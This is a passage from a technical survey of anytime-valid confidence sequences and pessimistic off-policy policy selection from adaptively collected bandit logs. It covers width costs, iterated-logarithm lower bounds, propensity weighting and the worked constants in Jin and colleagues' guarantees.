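Tuning for too small a sample is much safer than tuning for too large a sample. An experimenter who tunes for 100 observations and stops at 10,000 has a ratio of 1.82, but one who tunes for 10,000 and stops at 100 has a ratio of 4.53. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* therefore recommends erring on the low side. It also notes that real experiments cover a limited range of sample sizes, since many online experiments run for at least a week, to average over the days of the week, and very few run for more than 100 weeks.

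With $r = 100$, the normal mixture's width stays below twice the ordinary width from about 75 to 1.2 million observations. Howard and colleagues found that a different mixture, which they computed numerically, stays within a factor of two over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

A pessimist usually needs only a lower bound, and needs one for each of several options. Using a one-sided bound raises the ratio, while covering several options lowers it. For a single 95 per cent lower bound, the lowest ratio under the one-sided mixture formula is about 1.69, compared with 1.55 for a two-sided interval. Dividing $\delta$ among options makes each bound stricter, and the ratio is smaller at strict levels. For two-sided intervals, the lowest ratio falls to 1.34 for ten options and 1.21 for 1,000. The intervals get wider as options are added, but with 1,000 options, making them valid at every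 time adds relatively little to their width.

### Costs measured on AI systems

Requiring validity at every time can affect decisions less than it affects interval width. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) measured the effect on decisions for leaderboards, which rank AI models by benchmark score. In a simulation with 13 true differences between models, fixed-sample methods certified an average of 12.98 after 2,000 test items. The anytime-valid method certified 12.79, even though it allowed 200 looks at the data along the way. With some models nearly tied, the figures were 11.97 and 11.62 out of 15.

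The researchers ranked the twenty highest-scoring models on six real benchmarks. After a quarter of the items, the fixed-sample methods led by up to eight percentage points. By the halfway mark, the anytime-valid method had matched or overtaken the strongest of them on five benchmarks and was four points behind on the sixth. Most of the gaps between these models were large enough for either kind of method to detect, so the anytime-valid method's wider intervals changed few conclusions. It lagged most early on, when the data could barely separate the models.

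*Bounded Loops* (2026), which studies software for running AI agents, reports a greater loss of precision. Its fixed-sample upper bounds on two rates were 0.066 and 0.074, and the anytime-valid bounds from the same data were 0.192 and 0.214, nearly three times as high. The researchers used simulations to check whether their sequence was needlessly wide. It covered the true value essentially every time, but shrinking it to 60 per cent of its width cut coverage to about 26 per cent. They still preferred the anytime-valid bounds because they expected to keep adding test cases.

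### The law of the iterated logarithm

No construction can keep the width ratio below a fixed number forever. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of a sample mean, measured in standard errors, keeps returning to about $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ after $n$ observations, which grows without bound.

The double logarithm comes from the number of times the sample doubles. When a sample has doubled several times, most of its data are new, so its error is nearly a fresh draw from a normal distribution. A sample of $n$ has doubled about $\log_2 n$ times, and the largest of $k$ independent normal draws is about $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. Setting $k = \log_2 n$ gives roughly $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$, which grows only from 1.97 at a thousand observations to 2.58 at a trillion.

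In 1964, Farrell used this law to show that the cost is unavoidable for exponential families. Duchi and Haque (2024), in *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation*, proved it by another route that also covers logistic regression and many other estimation problems. Suppose an experimenter promises that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, their estimate will be within $w(n)$ of the truth at every $n$. For normal data with standard deviation $\sigma$, their theorem says that

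$$w(n) \ge \frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\ln\ln n}{n}} \quad \text{for infinitely many } n.$$

The proof hides an endless string of binary digits in the true mean. The $k$th digit shifts the mean by an amount proportional to $3^{-k}$, so an experimenter who keeps the promise can read off each digit once the estimate is precise enough. Let $n_k$ be the number of observations available when they read the $k$th digit. Even if they have read all the earlier digits correctly, their average chance of getting this one wrong is at least

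$$\frac14\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta_k n_k}{1-\delta}\right),$$

where $\Delta_k$, which is proportional to $9^{-k}$, measures how hard it is to tell the two possible values apart. The promise limits the sum of these chances to $\delta/(1-\delta)$. But the sum of $1/k$ over all $k$ is infinite, so infinitely many of the exponentials must be smaller than $1/k$, which requires $n_k > (1-\delta)\ln k/\Delta_k$. The factor $\ln k$ is the extra cost of being right about every digit. Since $n_k$ grows roughly like $9^k$, $k$ is proportional to $\ln n_k$, and $\ln k$ becomes $\ln\ln n$.

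This theorem describes a growth rate and gives no useful number for a real experiment. With $\delta = 0.05$, its bound exceeds the half-width of an ordinary 95 per cent interval only when $n$ has more than four million digits. The bound also applies to infinitely many $n$, not all, so a sequence can be narrower than the bound at selected sample sizes.

Duchi and Haque also show that a crude method achieves the best possible rate. The experimenter updates the estimate only at sample sizes that are powers of two, and gives the $k$th update a share $6\delta/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the permitted error. For normal data, the width ratio is 1.84 at 1,024 observations and rises to 2.60 at 2,047, just before the next update. The normal mixture is much narrower at both sizes, although its width shrinks more slowly in the long run. Even the stitched sequence, which has the optimal rate and uses all the data,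 becomes narrower than the mixture with $r = 100$ only after about 80 million observations.

### Matching an ordinary test at one planned size

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, argue that researchers have been giving up power (the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis) for anytime validity when they did not need to. Their example is a 5 per cent test of whether a normal mean is 0, with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 observations. If the true mean is 0.3, the ordinary one-sided z-test has a power of 91 per cent. A standard sequential test, which monitors the likelihood ratio of 0.3 to 0 and rejects when it reaches 20, has a power of 79 per cent by the hundredth observation. This comparison favours the sequential test, because it uses the true mean, which would have to be known in advance. If the mean has to be estimated as the observations arrive, the test's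 power is only 47 per cent.

Their alternative starts from the z-test and works backwards. After $n$ of the $N$ planned observations, the experimenter calculates the probability that the final test will reject, assuming that the hypothesis is true and given the data so far. For observations with a standard deviation of 1 and a sum of $S_n$, this is

$$\phi_n = \Phi\left(\frac{S_n - 1.645\sqrt N}{\sqrt{N-n}}\right),$$

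where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. It begins at 0.05. If the first 50 of 100 observations average 0.3, it is 0.42, and if the average is still 0.3 after 80, it is 0.95. At observation 100 it becomes exactly 1 or 0, in agreement with the z-test.

When the hypothesis is true, $\phi_n$ is a martingale, because the current probability of a future event equals the expected value of its probability after the next observation. The expected value of $\phi_n$ is therefore 0.05 at every stopping time, which is how Koning and van Meer define an anytime-valid test at the 5 per cent level. The same construction works for any valid test planned for $N$ observations, so the power at $N$ is never lower than the original test's.

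Before $N$, though, a value such as 0.95 isn't a rejection. An experimenter who has to stop can reject at random with probability $\phi_n$, or collect new data and use $\phi_n$ as the significance level for a second test. Random rejection at $n$ observations has a power of $\Phi(0.3n/\sqrt N - 1.645)$ in this example. The table compares it with an ordinary test that the experimenter had planned for $n$ observations from the start:

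| Observations | Power of a test planned for this number | Power of the test planned for 100, if stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 19% |
| 50 | 68% | 44% |
| 75 | 83% | 73% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% |

Validity at every time does not reduce power at 100 observations, but someone who stops at 50 would have done much better with a test designed for 50. Koning and van Meer say more generally that power has to refer to a particular time, and that other procedures can have more power earlier or later than $N$. The likelihood-ratio test is one such procedure. Without a limit on the sample size, it always rejects eventually, after about 70 observations on average when the true mean is 0.3.

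A pessimist needs a lower bound rather than a random rejection. Inverting the test directly gives no bound before observation $N$, because $\phi_n$ never reaches 1 with normal data. In 1982 Lan and colleagues proposed a rule that avoids this problem by rejecting as soon as $\phi_n$ exceeds some threshold $\gamma$, which multiplies the error rate by at most $1/\gamma$. To keep the overall error at 5 per cent with $\gamma = 0.9$, the experimenter plans the final test at the 4.5 per cent level. Its power is still at least 90 per cent, and it can reject early.

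Doing this for every candidate mean produces a lower bound that holds at all times up to $N$:

$$L_n = \hat\mu_n - \frac{1.695\sqrt N + 1.282\sqrt{N-n}}{n}.$$

For $N = 100$, this bound's penalty is 1.03 times that of an ordinary 95 per cent lower bound at 100 observations, 1.54 times at 80 and 2.24 times at 50. From about 73 observations onwards, this ratio is lower than the lowest the one-sided mixture achieves. So a pessimist with a firm deadline can have a bound almost as tight as the ordinary one at the deadline, and a usable one shortly before it. The bound cannot improve after the deadline, even with more data.

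### Matching the best evidence at every size

Corenflos (2026), in *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes*, asks whether a single e-process can stay within a fixed distance of the best e-value at every horizon $t$. The best e-value at $t$ is the one with the highest average logarithm when the alternative is true, chosen by someone who knows that the data will end at $t$. In the betting picture, this e-value makes wealth grow fastest.

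If the hypothesis under test specifies one distribution for the data, an e-process can match the best e-value at every horizon, because the likelihood ratio is both. Difficulty arises when the hypothesis allows many distributions. Corenflos studies normal observations with an unknown mean, testing the hypothesis that their variance is 1 against the alternative that it is some smaller number $s^2$. One could use this test to check whether a new machine is more consistent than the standard one.

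The best e-value at a fixed horizon depends on how closely the observations cluster around their own average. When the running average is far from the true mean, the observations look more tightly clustered than they are, which inflates the evidence for a small variance. An e-process must remain valid under every stopping rule, including one that stops at such a moment, even though an experimenter would need to know the true mean to follow that rule.

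By the law of the iterated logarithm, such moments keep recurring. Corenflos proves that guarding against this costs a loss in average log-evidence that grows like

$$(1-s^2)\ln\ln T$$

over all horizons up to $T$, and constructs one e-process that achieves this rate at every horizon. No e-process can do better in the worst case over the unknown mean. If the alternative's variance is at least 1, the loss stays bounded. The result answers a question that Grünwald and colleagues had raised in *Safe Testing*, about when an anytime-valid method can keep its loss bounded.

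The loss is small in practice. When $s = 0.5$, each observation adds about 0.32 to the best log-evidence on average. Corenflos calculates that the extra loss at 100,000 observations is below 1.1, which is less than four observations add on average. A researcher who only wants to reject at a fixed level can avoid this loss, because rejecting when the unadjusted e-value reaches $1/\delta$ still has an error rate of at most $\delta$. The adjustment is needed only if the number at the stopping time has to be a genuine e-value, for instance because another team will multiply it by its own evidence.

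The two papers seem to disagree because they set different targets. Koning and van Meer choose one sample size in advance and match the best test there. Corenflos requires near-optimal evidence at every sample size, but agrees that anytime validity does not prevent a match at one size. An e-process can trivially achieve that match by staying at zero until the chosen sample size and then jumping to the best e-value for that size.

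Corenflos also measures performance differently from Koning and van Meer. Corenflos uses average log-evidence, and in the z-test example the likelihood ratio of 0.3 to 0 loses nothing by this measure because it has the highest average at every horizon. Koning and van Meer use power, and by their measure the same likelihood ratio loses 12 percentage points at observation 100. The z-test gets this extra power by ending with either a rejection or no evidence at all, so a later batch can't build on a near miss. Whether anytime validity sacrifices anything therefore depends on whether the experimenter has a real deadline and what they want to have if the result is inconclusive.

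### Planned looks and limited horizons

An experimenter who will look at the data only a few times doesn't need protection at every moment. The simplest alternative is to divide the permitted error equally among the looks and compute an ordinary interval at each:

| Planned looks | Error allowed at each look | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 1.31 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.78 |

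With up to 20 looks, this method gives intervals at least as narrow as the normal mixture's, even at the sample size where the mixture widens an ordinary interval least. It requires a maximum number of looks and an ordinary interval that is accurate at the stricter level. The looks must also come at sample sizes fixed in advance. A bandit algorithm violates this condition for individual arms, since looking after every 1,000 visitors doesn't fix how many of them saw each headline.

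Equal division is somewhat wasteful because successive looks share data. Pocock's correction accounts for this and lowers the ratio for five equally spaced looks from 1.31 to 1.23.

Unequal shares of $\delta$ remove the need to set a maximum number of looks. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) gives the $t$th look a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$, and these shares never add up to more than $\delta$, however many looks there are. The ratio is 1.10 at the first look, 1.84 at the tenth and 2.38 at the hundredth. This suits someone who looks once a month, but someone who looks after every observation would do better with a mixture.

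Mathis and Waudby-Smith's confidence horizons are a compromise between planned looks and a full confidence sequence. They allow continuous monitoring, but only from a starting sample size $m$ up to a limit $\Delta m$. The result is an ordinary interval when $\Delta = 1$ and approaches a sequence that is valid forever as $\Delta$ grows.

Experimenters can also choose how to spread the extra width over this period. One version keeps the width ratio constant, as Pocock's correction does for planned looks. For a tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 observations, a standard approximation puts this ratio at about 1.45. The best-tuned normal mixture reaches about 1.60 somewhere in the same range. Another version, modelled on the O'Brien–Fleming rule from medical trials, uses very little of the permitted error at first and most of it near the end. Its ratio falls from about 3.6 at the start of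 the range to 1.14 at the end. This suits an experimenter who expects to use all the data but wants to be able to stop for a dramatic result.

These intervals are approximate, and their coverage approaches the stated level as $m$ grows. They can work under some forms of adaptive sampling. Mathis and Waudby-Smith simulated an experiment with six arms that sent more subjects to the arms with more variable outcomes, and monitored it from the 500th subject. Coverage was close to 95 per cent for every arm, although slightly lower for some. Their theorem requires the variance of the estimates to converge to a fixed value, and they warn that some bandit algorithms don't satisfy conditions of this kind.

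### Fresh test data

Another way to keep ordinary intervals is to make the choice with one dataset and compute the bound from another. If an experimenter fixes the size and sampling plan of the second dataset before collecting it, nothing in the first can bias the bound. This protects against adaptive sampling, stopping and choice.

Because the bound uses only the held-back data, it is wider than an ordinary interval computed from all the data. Holding back a fraction $h$ makes it $1/\sqrt h$ times as wide, or 1.41 times when half is held back. Holding back 42 per cent gives the same ratio as the normal mixture at its best. The comparison is more favourable when there are many options. Splitting the error among 1,000 options roughly doubles the width of an ordinary interval, but the held-back data have to support only one bound, for the option already chosen.

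Data count as fresh for only one test. If a developer adjusts the policy after a disappointing bound and tests it again on the same data, the second bound has no guarantee. A test on new data is valid on its own, but a developer who keeps testing until one test passes will eventually pass a bad policy unless the permitted error is divided among the attempts. The second half of a bandit's log is not a fresh sample either, because the algorithm was still adapting to results while collecting it.

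### Asymptotic sequences

Asymptotic confidence sequences remove the other source of width that Mathis and Waudby-Smith identify, the requirement of exact coverage in small samples. They keep the normal-mixture formula and only estimate the standard deviation, so the width ratios in the first table still apply, but the actual width changes. For a headline with a 1 per cent click rate, the true standard deviation is about 0.1, while an exact sequence based only on the fact that rewards lie between 0 and 1 has to use 0.5. The asymptotic sequence is therefore about five times narrower. Exact betting and empirical-Bernstein sequences achieve much of this reduction when the bounds on the rewards are known.

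Some problems have no exact method. One is estimating a treatment's effect from observational records, because the estimate depends on quantities that researchers also have to learn from the data, such as each patient's chance of receiving the treatment. *Online Data Collection for Efficient Semiparametric Inference* (Gupta, Lipton and Childers, 2024) extends asymptotic confidence sequences to experiments in which the researcher chooses which data source to query next. For example, a researcher with one source that records treatments and another that records outcomes might use the current estimates to decide how to divide a budget between them.

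Validity is hardest to guarantee at the start of the experiment. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that proving an acceptable error rate only for monitoring that begins late enough is uninformative, because even a sequence with only 50 per cent coverage would pass. Such a sequence makes almost all its mistakes early, so the chance of a mistake during monitoring shrinks to zero as the start is delayed. Their own guarantee therefore compares the sequence with an exact one.

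*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) runs into the same issue with data that arrive in groups. It makes the tuning constant grow in proportion to $m$ to obtain a meaningful error rate for monitoring that starts after $m$ groups, but it offers no guarantee for an analyst who starts with the first few groups. *Adaptive Experimentation for Censored Survival Outcomes* (2026) reports that almost all coverage failures occur in a short initial period. No general rule determines how long to wait, and the wait must be longest when rewards are rare or extreme. A pessimist has particular reason to distrust a high lower bound from an option with few records, because the approximation is worst there and a false bound is most likely to win the comparison.

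### Ordinary intervals after a stable algorithm

If a stable bandit algorithm collected the data, an experimenter with a large sample can use ordinary intervals, so the width ratio is 1. Praharaj and Khamaru note that such intervals are often substantially shorter than anytime-valid ones, and the difference is larger in models where many arms share parameters, because the extra width of anytime-valid bounds there also grows with the number of parameters.

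The designer must choose the algorithm with this in mind. Praharaj and Khamaru (2025), in *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity*, modify EXP4, which keeps a weight on each of several fixed policies and moves weight towards those with lower losses. They add a small penalty for uneven weights, which stops chance results from pushing the weights to extremes. They prove that the modified algorithm is stable and that its regret is still the best possible up to logarithmic factors. Their proof assumes that contexts are independent draws from one distribution, that the noise is bounded with constant variance, and that every policy tries a sufficient variety of actions. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) applies the same strategy to other bandit algorithms.

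Stability solves only the problem of adaptive sampling. The theorem covers an interval computed once, after a number of rounds fixed in advance. A developer who checks the interval every day and stops when the result looks good faces the same rising error rate as Armitage's medical researchers. One who picks the best of several arms still has to divide $\delta$ among them. The approximation can also take many rounds to become accurate, as with UCB1 when arms are tied. A team can use ordinary intervals if it controls the algorithm and will analyse the results once, but it has to use the wider ones if it inherits a log from an unknown algorithm or doesn't know when it will stop.

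## Pessimistic policy choice from adaptively collected logs

An arm's confidence sequence uses only that arm's records. This isn't enough for a policy that depends on context, because the algorithm that collected the log also determined which visitors saw which headline. If a bandit has learned to show a sports headline mainly to sports fans, the headline's click rate in the log is higher than it would be among all visitors. Analysts correct for this with propensities, the probabilities with which the data-collecting policy chose each action in a given context.

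### Weighting by propensity

Suppose a site shows a headline to one visitor in five, at random. To estimate how many clicks it would get if everyone saw it, an analyst can count each of its clicks five times. More generally, let $e_t$ be the propensity, in round $t$, of the action that policy $\pi$ would take for visitor $X_t$. The inverse-propensity estimate of the policy's value is the average over all rounds of the score

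$$\Gamma_t(\pi) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t = \pi(X_t)\}}{e_t}\,Y_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the action in the log and $Y_t$ its reward. The score is zero whenever the log and the policy disagree. Its expected value, given the visitor and everything that happened before, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma_t(\pi) \mid X_t, \text{history}] = e_t\cdot\frac{1}{e_t}\cdot\mu(X_t,\pi(X_t)) = \mu(X_t,\pi(X_t)).$$

The propensity can depend on the history in any way. Once the history and the visitor are known, it is a fixed number and cancels from the expected score. Averaging over visitors then gives $Q(\pi)$, so each score is unbiased given the past, even when the scores depend on one another.

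A variant of the earlier coin game shows the effect. A player tosses a fair coin, then tosses it again with probability 90 per cent after heads and 10 per cent after tails. The sample mean has an expected value of 0.4. With weighting, heads on the second toss counts as 1.11 after a first head and as 10 after a first tail, and a skipped toss counts as 0. The average of the two rounds' scores has an expected value of exactly 0.5. But its standard deviation is 0.83, compared with 0.42 for the sample mean, mostly because of the rare score of 10.

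In the original game the player never tossed again after tails, so the propensity of tossing was then zero, and no weight can correct for that. Greedy rules and UCB1 cause the same problem because they choose actions deterministically. Thompson sampling gives every action a positive probability, but someone has to compute and record it. Jin and colleagues point out that analysts can't recover missing propensities from a single adaptive log without strong assumptions. If a site ignores context, the arm-by-arm confidence sequences need no propensities and still work with UCB1.

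The precision of the estimate depends on overlap, which is how often the data-collecting policy took the actions that $\pi$ would take. With little overlap, a few heavily weighted records determine the estimate.

A reward predictor can reduce this noise. The doubly robust score starts from a prediction $\hat\mu_t$ for every visitor and uses the log to correct it:

$$\Gamma_t(\pi) = \hat\mu_t(X_t,\pi(X_t)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t = \pi(X_t)\}}{e_t}\big(Y_t - \hat\mu_t(X_t,\pi(X_t))\big).$$

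If an action has a propensity of 0.1 and always yields a reward of 0.8, its plain score is 8 when it is chosen and 0 otherwise. With a predicted reward of 0.7, the doubly robust scores are 1.7 and 0.7. Both methods average 0.8, but the standard deviation falls from 2.4 to 0.3. A bad predictor adds noise but no bias, as long as the analyst fits it only to earlier rounds. The name "doubly robust" comes from studies with estimated propensities, where accurate predictions can limit the damage from errors in the propensities, and accurate propensities can limit the damage from errors in the predictions.

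### Off-policy confidence sequences

Because each score is unbiased given the past, a gambler can bet on it. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, used this to build confidence sequences for the value of a policy that nobody has run. They assumed independent records from a fixed data-collecting policy. Let $w_t$ be the importance weight, the probability of the logged action under $\pi$ divided by its propensity. To test whether the policy's value is $q$, the gambler multiplies their wealth in each round by

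$$1 + \lambda_1(w_t - 1) + \lambda_2(w_tY_t - q).$$

The $\lambda_1$ bet is a hedge. The weights have mean 1, so the gambler can't profit from betting on them in the long run. But when the weights happen to be large, the weighted rewards tend to be large too, and a bet on the weights can offset some of that chance variation.

Karampatziakis and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 simulated logs of 100,000 records each, with weights as high as 100. With both bets, the 95 per cent sequence's coverage approached 95 per cent from above. Without the hedge, coverage stayed higher than necessary. The method was also fast enough for routine use. It processed 500,000 records in 32 seconds, while a version that optimised its bets exactly took more than four hours and produced intervals that were no narrower. In a test on images of handwritten digits, a reward predictor greatly improved the lower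 bound but made the upper bound somewhat worse. Splitting the gambler's money between a game with the predictor and one without it gave the better bound on each side.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this to data-collecting policies that learn as they go. Its sequences also don't require a known limit on the weights. This matters in a trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in 1,000 in a small high-risk group. Most weights are 5, but the largest is 1,000, and a bound based on the largest would be very wide.

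A gambler who bets that the true value is above $q$ gains from high scores and only needs protection against low ones. Plain weighted rewards are never below zero, so large weights are harmless. A reward predictor removes this protection, because a doubly robust score can be as low as minus the largest weight. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore truncate the predictions:

$$\phi_t = w_t\big(Y_t - g_t(X_t,A_t)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[g_t(X_t,a)\big], \qquad g_t(x,a) = \min\left\{\hat\mu_t(x,a),\ \frac{c}{w_t(x,a)}\right\}.$$

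Truncating the prediction in both places keeps the score unbiased, and the score can't fall below $-c$. The gambler's multiplier is $1+\lambda_t(\phi_t - q)$, with $\lambda_t$ between 0 and $1/(q+c)$. Setting $c=0$ gives plain weighting. A larger $c$ makes more use of the predictor but forces smaller bets, so the bound is looser early on and tighter later. One suggestion is to set $c$ to the median of the earlier weights. For an upper bound, the analyst applies the same method to $1-Y_t$.

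These bets assume that the policy's value is constant. In a simulation where it changed abruptly after 1,000 rounds, the betting sequence no longer covered the average value. Waudby-Smith and colleagues offer another sequence for the average of the policy's values so far. It depends on a running measure of variance,

$$V_t = \sum_{i=1}^t\left(\frac{\phi_i}{1+c} - \hat\xi_{i-1}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat\xi_{i-1}$ is the average of the earlier scaled scores, capped at $1/(1+c)$. A version based on stitching subtracts a penalty whose largest part is

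$$\frac{1+c}{t}\sqrt{2.13\,V_t\,\ell_t}, \qquad \ell_t = 2\ln(\ln V_t + 1) + \ln\frac{1.65}{\delta}.$$

As with ordinary means, a mixture version was tighter in their simulations.

Visitors and rewards may drift, but not in response to earlier actions. If a site's recommendations change what its users like, the confidence sequence still covers an average, but not the reward that $\pi$ would have earned if the site had used $\pi$ from the start.

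Waudby-Smith and colleagues also show how to compare two policies using one sequence for the difference in their values, which avoids splitting the permitted error between two sequences. They also bound the whole distribution of rewards under a new policy, and these bounds are valid for every quantile and at every time. A cautious developer could use these bounds to choose a policy by its worst 5 per cent of outcomes instead of its average.

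### Searching a whole class of policies

A pessimistic method can split the permitted error $\delta$ equally among $m$ policies, giving each $\delta/m$. A class such as "show headline A to visitors above some age and headline B to the rest" contains infinitely many policies, one for every cut-off. But on any log of $T$ visitors, these policies produce at most $T+1$ different patterns of choices, so the correction for multiple policies only has to account for those patterns.

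The Natarajan dimension measures how fast the number of patterns can grow. A class shatters a set of visitors if there are two rules that disagree about every visitor in the set and, for every way of picking one of the two rules for each visitor, some policy in the class makes exactly those choices. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The age rules have dimension 1, because no cut-off gives A to the younger of two visitors and B to the older. With $K$ actions, a class of dimension $d$ produces at most $(TK^2)^d$ patterns, so the statistical penalty for searching it is about the same as for searching a list of that many policies.

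Jin and colleagues choose the policy that maximises $\hat Q(\pi) - \beta V(\pi)$, where $\hat Q(\pi)$ is the average doubly robust score and $\beta$ sets the scale of the penalty. $V(\pi)$ is the largest of three quantities:

$$V_s = \frac1T\sqrt{\sum_t\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_t=\pi(X_t)\}}{e_t^2}}, \qquad V_p = \frac1T\sqrt{\sum_t\frac{1}{e_t}}, \qquad V_h = \frac1T\left(\sum_t\frac{1}{e_t^3}\right)^{1/4}.$$

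$V_s$ measures the noise from the records that match the policy, but it can be misleading on its own. If a policy's actions have a propensity of 0.001, a log of 100 rounds probably contains no matches, and $V_s$ is then zero, as though the estimate were certain. $V_p$ uses the expected number of matches instead of the actual number and equals 3.2 in this case. $V_h$ accounts for the randomness of $V_s$ and equals 5.6. It exceeds $V_p$ only when some propensities are below $1/T$.

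None of the three uses the rewards, so an analyst could compute the penalty before seeing any clicks. For the same reason, a good reward predictor doesn't reduce the penalty. Good predictions do narrow the off-policy confidence sequences, because their variance measure is computed from the scores.

If the data-collecting policy is fixed, Jin and colleagues prove that every policy's estimate is within its penalty of the truth, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when

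$$\beta \ge 10\sqrt{2\big(d\ln(TK^2) + \ln(16/\delta)\big)}.$$

If the policy adapts to past results, they require

$$\beta \ge 67\,(\ln T)^{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d\ln(TK^2) + \ln(16/\delta)},$$

where $\alpha \ge 1$ limits how small the propensities can get. With $\alpha = 1$, every propensity must be at least $1/T$. In both cases the pessimist loses at most twice the best policy's penalty, $2\beta V(\pi^*)$.

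Adaptive data make the proof harder because changing one outcome changes all later propensities. For each round, the proof uses a hypothetical second action and reward, drawn from the same propensities after the same history. Swapping the real and hypothetical pairs doesn't change their joint distribution, so the difference between their scores is as likely to be positive as negative. An inequality for symmetric sums then bounds the total error relative to its observed size.

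### How good the guarantee can be

The pessimistic learner's loss depends on overlap only for the best policy. If a fixed data-collecting policy takes the best policy's actions with propensity at least $C$, the loss is at most of order $\sqrt{d/(CT)}$, up to logarithmic factors, even if the log hardly covers the other policies. Earlier guarantees for greedy learners needed a minimum propensity for every action.

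Jin and colleagues also give a lower bound. For any method of learning from such logs, there is a problem in which its average loss is at least $0.12\sqrt{d/(CT)}$, so no method can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

If the propensities of the best policy's actions in an adaptive log shrink no faster than $t^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ below 1, the loss is at most of order $\sqrt{d/T^{1-\gamma}}$, again up to logarithms. A matching lower bound shows this rate is the best possible. When $\gamma = 1/2$, halving the loss takes 16 times as many rounds, instead of 4 times as many when $\gamma = 0$. The case $\gamma = 0$ applies if the bandit keeps choosing the best policy's actions at a steady rate. Pessimistic policy choice then learns at the usual rate, however quickly the bandit stops choosing other actions.

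The adaptive theorem allows adaptive sampling but not adaptive stopping, because the number of rounds $T$ must be fixed in advance. An analyst can rerun the method each time the log doubles, using the same shrinking shares of $\delta$ as in Duchi and Haque's doubling method. Even at the 24th doubling, after nearly 17 million rounds, dividing $\delta$ this way increases the penalty by less than 15 per cent.

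### A worked example

The constants are a much bigger problem. Suppose a site has two headlines, each with a propensity of one half, and a class of dimension 1, such as the age rules. Let $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$. $V_s$ and $V_p$ are then both about $\sqrt{2/T}$, and $V_h$ is smaller. With fixed data collection, the bound on the loss is

$$2\beta V = 20\sqrt{2\ln(1280\,T)}\,\sqrt{\frac2T}.$$

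Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this is useful only once it falls below 1, which takes about 27,800 rounds. Under the adaptive theorem, it takes about 13.95 million rounds, even if the propensities stay at one half throughout.

A site can use simpler bounds if it only needs to choose between the two headlines, without using age. The table compares these bounds, and its entries for the confidence sequences assume that half of visitors click.

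| Bound | What it allows for | Rounds until loss bound is below 1 | Below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, two headlines, even split | One planned look | 18 | 1,750 |
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues, stitched, two headlines | Adaptive sampling and stopping | About 350 | About 10,000 |
| Jin and colleagues, fixed collection | Any class of dimension 1 | 27,800 | 3.6 million |
| Jin and colleagues, adaptive collection | Any class of dimension 1, adaptive sampling | 13.95 million | 2.2 billion |

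Only a small part of the gap arises because the class of age rules is harder to search than a list of two headlines. Most of it comes from constants introduced to make the proof work. After 27,800 rounds, the lower bound shows only that there is some problem on which every method loses at least 0.001, while the upper bound is 1. The two bounds shrink at the same rate but differ by a factor of about 1,000. A developer with a short list of candidates would do much better with a separate off-policy confidence sequence for each one.

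### Choosing the penalty by cross-validation

In practice, Jin and colleagues pick $\beta$ by cross-validation. They divide the log into consecutive blocks, learn a policy from the early blocks with each candidate $\beta$, estimate its value on the later ones, and keep the $\beta$ with the highest average estimate. The order of the blocks matters because later propensities depend on earlier data. They call the procedure heuristic and don't analyse its theoretical properties.

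They tested pessimism on simulated logs from Thompson sampling with ten actions. The sampler's propensities had a floor of $T^{-a}/10$, with $a$ equal to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, or no floor at all. For 10,000 rounds, $a = 0.5$ allows propensities as low as 0.001. Over 200 repetitions of each setting, the pessimistic learner generally earned more reward than the greedy learner, with the largest advantage at $a = 0.5$. At that value, the greedy learner got worse as the log grew, even when the sampler's reward model was correct. At $a = 0.8$, the greedy learner did relatively well in some settings. Jin and colleagues attribute a similar pattern in simpler simulations to the log containing so few bad actions that the estimates naturally favoured good ones.

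Pessimism helped less when the log had poor overlap with the best policy. In simulations that alternated between sampling mostly good and mostly bad actions, a small penalty improved on the greedy rule, but a large one could hurt performance. When good actions were rare throughout, both the pessimistic and greedy rules did badly.

Jin and colleagues also turned 33 public classification datasets into bandit problems, with one action per class and a noisy reward that averaged 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. They again collected the logs with Thompson sampling, and they used cross-validation to choose $\beta$ from eight values between 0.1 and 15. The pessimistic learner beat the greedy one on many of the datasets, with clear margins at $a = 0.5$ and $0.8$. At $a = 0.2$, where every action kept a reasonable propensity, the two performed about equally well.

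These penalties are far below what the theorem requires. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and a class of dimension 1, the adaptive theorem requires $\beta$ to be at least 900, and the decision trees in the experiments are more complex. So the gains are evidence that penalising policies with little overlap helps, but they don't show that the penalised values are lower confidence bounds.

Some of these values may still give valid bounds, since the theorem's constants are so loose. In the two-headline example, if half of visitors click and the analyst uses plain weighting, $\beta = 1$ subtracts about 1.6 standard errors, which gives about 95 per cent coverage for one policy at one planned sample size. But $\beta = 0.1$ gives only about 56 per cent, and cross-validation will select it if it produces the highest estimated reward. The procedure optimises average reward and never checks coverage,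 so a developer who needs a safety guarantee must set $\beta$ another way.

The search for the best policy is also approximate. Jin and colleagues start from the greedy policy and repeatedly optimise a simpler substitute for the penalised value. The loss guarantee weakens by the amount that the final policy's lower bound falls below the true maximum.

### Identifying the best policy while the log grows

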